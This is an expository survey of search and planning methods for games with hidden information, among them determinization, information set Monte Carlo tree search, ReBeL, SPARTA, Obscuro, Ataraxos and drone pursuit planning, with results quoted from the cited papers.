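The 40/40/20 mix is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by deviating alone. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average result even if the opponent knows the policy. Here the policy has to be random, because any predictable choice loses to some reply. However, the equilibrium mix doesn't exploit mistakes. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages zero, while playing paper would earn one point per game.

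Ordinary lookahead cannot find this 40/40/20 mix. If the planner looks one move ahead and gives each choice its equilibrium value, all three choices are worth zero, so the mix scores the same as always playing rock. But an opponent would respond to a player who always chose rock, so the value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it.

### Guessing the hidden cards

Determinization is a simple way to search a game with hidden information. The planner guesses the hidden cards, searches the game as if all the cards were visible, and repeats this with other guesses. It then plays the move that did best overall. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) reviews the method's successes, which include a bridge program that played at the level of human experts and a solitaire program that won about 35% of its games, more than double the estimated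 rate for people.

The main error of determinization is strategy fusion, in which the search picks different actions in situations that the player cannot tell apart. Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. The player can take 5 points and stop, or guess the colour, winning 10 points if the guess is right and losing 10 if it is wrong.

| Card | Stop | Guess red | Guess black | Best guess if the card is visible |
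|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Black | 5 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In each search the planner sees the card and guesses correctly, so guessing appears to be worth 10 points. Its true value is zero, and the player should stop. Sampling more cards does not correct the error. QMDP makes the same error in the Tiger problem, where it values waiting as if the tiger were about to become visible.

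EPIMC, an algorithm by Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, reduces strategy fusion by making the search wait longer before it treats the cards as visible. Here, keeping the card face down for one more decision would be enough.

Determinization also ignores what the opponent's earlier moves reveal. An opponent with an ace might already have played it, so guesses that give the opponent an ace can be very unlikely. And because the simulated opponent sees every card, hiding cards gains the planner nothing in the simulation.

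### One tree for what a player knows

Cowling and colleagues' information set tree search combines all the guesses about the hidden cards in one tree. Each node stands for an information set, which contains all the states that a player cannot tell apart. Every simulation samples the hidden cards and then uses only moves legal with those cards. In the example, simulations with a red card and a black card reach the same node, where guessing red and guessing black both average zero, so the planner correctly stops.

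This resembles POMCP, but the search also chooses the opponent's moves, using the opponent's rewards. The opponent's legal moves depend on the sampled cards, so some moves are rarely available. A move's exploration bonus therefore counts only the visits in which that move was available. Otherwise the search would try a rare move almost every time it came up.

A single tree still allows some strategy fusion if the opponent's moves are hidden. In a board game with concealed pieces, for example, the search might plan different replies to a strong piece and a weak piece moving, although the two moves look the same. Cowling and colleagues therefore developed a version with one tree per player. Each simulation moves down all the trees at once. The player to move chooses from their own tree, and the other trees record only what their owners would see.

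The researchers compared these methods with determinization in three games, using 10,000 simulations per decision. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with concealed pieces, every version of information set search beat determinization. The version with separate trees won 30 of 64 games against experienced human players. In a four-in-a-row game where neither player sees the other's marks, only the version with separate trees beat determinization.

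In the card game dou dizhu, information set search won 42.3% of games and determinization won 43.6%. The opponents have about 88 possible leading plays in a single deal, but about 1,500 different ones across 1,000 sampled deals. Many simulations therefore try a new move at the same node, and the search rarely goes deeper.

In the four-in-a-row game, information set search became weaker relative to determinization when both had more than 1.5 seconds per move. Information set search samples only what the player cannot see, so the simulated opponent knows everything the player knows from the start. With enough time, the search finds no way to win against such an opponent and plays at random. It also cannot exploit what the real opponent does not know, for the same reason. Sampling the player's own private information as well would not fix this, because the search would then plan as if the player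 were about to forget that information.

Information set search also treats all possible states as equally likely, even when the opponent's earlier moves make some more likely than others. Cowling and colleagues did not prove that it converges to an equilibrium.

### Learning to play unpredictably

*Multiple Tree for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Auger, 2011) also gives each player a separate tree but aims to find an equilibrium. Every simulation starts from the beginning of the game, so the search needs no assumption about how the players reached the current position. Each tree contains only its owner's moves and observations.

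Auger replaces UCT with EXP3, a rule that chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher total rewards. It divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. A reward of 1 from an action chosen 10% of the time therefore counts as 10, which makes up for the action being tried less often. If two players use EXP3 in a zero-sum game with a single simultaneous move, the frequencies of their choices converge to an equilibrium.

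The test game was phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks and discover that a square is taken only when they try to use it. The search ran 50 million simulations in less than an hour. The table compares the search with a random player and a "belief sampler", which lists the possible boards and favours moves that would be best on many of them if the player could see the board. Each cell gives the percentages of games that the first player won and lost.

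| First player | Against Auger's search | Against the random player | Against the belief sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auger's search | 85 / 4 | 93 / 2 | 82 / 3 |
| Random player | 41 / 47 | 59 / 28 | 30 / 53 |
| Belief sampler | 68 / 22 | 79 / 12 | 56 / 28 |

The top left cell gives an estimate of 0.81 for the game's value to the first player. Moving second, the belief sampler beat the random player in 53% of games, compared with 47% for Auger's search. An equilibrium policy protects against strong opponents but doesn't necessarily make the most of weak ones.

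Auger then fixed each player's policy and let an opponent learn to beat it. As first player, Auger's search held up in the long run, while the belief sampler's results fell far below the value of the game. The search's advantage was less clear when it played second.

Auger left open how quickly the method approaches an equilibrium and how to search from the middle of a game. Searching from the middle requires a belief about the real state, which depends on how the opponent has played so far.

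### One public belief instead of many nested ones

The second problem has a solution if the players know each other's policies. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, always raises with a king, and raises one time in three with a jack. After a raise, the probability of a king is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

Both players can do this calculation, and each knows that the other can. The player who raised therefore knows exactly what the opponent believes, without having to model the opponent's reasoning to some level of nesting. A public belief state is a distribution over all the players' private information, computed from public events and the players' policies. Each player can work out their own belief by combining this distribution with what they privately know.

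Brown and colleagues explain this with a card game in which each of two players has one of 52 cards but cannot look at it. The players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who sees the cards acts for them. The game is strategically the same as one in which players see their own cards, but neither player knows anything that the other does not. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

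The number of possible positions and moves is infinite, so ordinary tree search would not work well. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, instead trains on games against itself as follows:

1. Starting from the current public belief state, build a game tree of fixed depth.
2. Repeatedly adjust both players' policies in the tree, giving more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. A neural network estimates the values at the leaves, which change whenever the policies and beliefs do.
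3. Use the resulting values at the root to train the network.
4. Pick one of the leaves as the next starting point, and repeat until the game ends.

Step 2 uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its policies approaches an equilibrium. ReBeL searches a tree but does not use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree one simulation at a time.

ReBeL has no access to a real opponent's policy. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors where the equilibrium policy plays rock 40% of the time, computing one likely opponent policy and playing the best reply could lead ReBeL to play paper every time. It therefore stops CFR after a random number of rounds and assumes that both players follow the policies from that round. A single search may choose rock with certainty, but this is safe if 40% of searches do so.

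In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, over 7,500 hands. It won an average of 0.165 big blinds (forced opening bets) per hand and never took more than five seconds for a decision. However, its network needs an input for every private hand a player might have. Hold'em has 1,326 such hands, but many games have far too many possibilities to list.

### Searching with a partner

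Public beliefs are also useful in cooperative games such as Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPARTA, a search method for teams that agree on a policy beforehand.

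In the simplest version, one player searches and the others follow the agreed policy, so the searcher faces a POMDP. The searcher keeps an exact belief about their own cards and updates it using how likely the partners' actions would be under each possible hand. For each available action, the searcher runs rollouts in which everyone follows the agreed policy afterward, then takes the action with the best average result. The search looks only one step ahead and builds no tree. Apart from sampling error, it never does worse than the agreed policy.

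If both players search, neither follows the agreed policy exactly, and they will misread each other's actions. To prevent this, each player in SPARTA repeats the partner's search, using the same random numbers, for every set of cards the partner might be looking at. There can be nearly 10 million possibilities, so the players postpone this step until hints have reduced the number below an agreed limit. A player who cannot yet reconstruct the partner's search follows the agreed policy.

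| Agreed policy | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, hand-written | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD, trained | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With SAD, search by one player raised the share of perfect games from 56% to 71%, and search by both raised it to 75.5%. With SmartBot, a game took about 2 processor-hours when one player searched and up to 90 when both did. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead adjusts a trained policy during play, which makes it practical for both players to look two or more steps ahead.

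### Why this fails with an unknown partner

SPARTA assumes that each player knows the others' policies exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for robots in one factory or cars from one company, but not for agents in general. Even players who shared a policy did poorly when several of them searched independently, each assuming that the others were not searching.

The danger is greatest when actions have agreed meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a team whose players hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Suppose the card has a 0.3 probability of being safe to play, and a partner who follows the convention gives the hint 90% of the time when it is safe and 5% of the time when it isn't. The hint raises the probability to about 0.89, so the player plays the card. If the partner doesn't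 know the convention and is equally likely to give the hint either way, the probability stays at 0.3, and playing the card is a mistake 70% of the time.

A wrong assumption about the other player's policy does less harm in a two-player zero-sum game than in a cooperative one, because an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees its result against any opponent. A cooperative team can fail even if each player follows an excellent convention, because the conventions may differ.

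A 2018 Hanabi competition had two tracks, according to *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019). One teamed each agent with copies of itself, and the other used random groups of unknown agents. To play well in the second track, an agent had to model its partners' strategies, which it could do by keeping a belief over their types.

If the partners are people, the search can also stay close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) trains a policy on human games and penalizes SPARTA for departing from it. The resulting player predicted human moves at least as well as the original policy and scored much higher when playing with copies of itself.

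### The strongest recent results

In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to play the game better than the best humans. A public belief state for this game would have to cover every position that the players' common knowledge allows, and there can be $10^{18}$ of these, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

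Obscuro lists the positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred. It discards a position from its earlier search if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. It then expands a game tree while a version of CFR computes an equilibrium for the current tree. During each expansion, one player follows the current equilibrium strategy and the other explores with a rule based on PUCT. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates new positions as if both players could see the whole board, so the error of determinization remains only at the edge of the tree.

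The discarded positions can matter, so Obscuro is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In 1,000 games against the best earlier program, it won 834, drew 33 and lost 133.

Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 concealed pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for less than $8,000. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one.

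Ataraxos searches without growing a tree. One neural network predicts the opponent's pieces, and another plays both sides for up to 40 moves after each candidate move and evaluates the positions reached. Ataraxos then shifts its policy toward the moves with the best average evaluations, with a penalty for moving too far from the trained policy, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted policy. The table shows how parts of the search affect its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

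| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with guesses that ignore how the opponent plays | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1733 |

Without the penalty, Ataraxos played much worse with search than without it. The search found moves that worked against the trained policy but failed against other opponents, as best replies to a fixed model often do.

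The same methods played Hanabi better than SPARTA. In two-player games, they averaged 24.65 points and achieved a perfect score 77.5% of the time. Scores rose as more players searched, presumably because the penalty keeps each player close to the policy the others expect. But Sokota and colleagues point out that their search updates the policy only once, which limits how much it can gain from extra computation.

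Training alone can also produce strong play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by self-play for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Continuous movement

Robots and drones move through continuous space, so a planner cannot list all their possible actions. Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed an online planner for games with continuous actions in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*. In one example, a drone chases another, and both have forward-facing cameras. The evader does not know which side the pursuer is coming from, so it should look briefly to one side and then choose its route based on what it sees.

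Each particle contains both drones' positions and recent observations. A small neural network for each drone turns its observations into actions. The planner simulates the chase from a sample of particles, then adjusts each drone's network to improve that drone's result. It repeats this process, called gradient play, until neither drone's result improves much.

The planner moves most particles forward using only the computed policies, not its own drone's observations. Both drones can therefore compute the same distribution, much like a public belief state, and neither needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. To keep the particles close to reality, the planner updates about 10% of them with its real observations.

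Krusniak and colleagues compared this planner with one that did not plan for future observations. When both drones used the simpler planner, the pursuer's average penalty, based on its distance from the evader, was 12.6. It fell to 10.0 when only the pursuer used the new planner, and rose to 14.0 when only the evader did. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.9, so these differences are uncertain. In a version with obstacles to hide behind, the new planner helped the pursuer but slightly hurt the evader.

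The planner is still too slow for real drones, since 100 rounds of adjustment in the basic chase take about 8.5 seconds per drone. The two drones may also find different equilibria, so that the pursuer expects the evader to turn right while the evader plans to turn left. Solving the game several times and applying each solution to some of the particles reduces the harm from this mismatch. The planner considers only deterministic policies, so it may never settle on a solution in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every predictable choice can be beaten.
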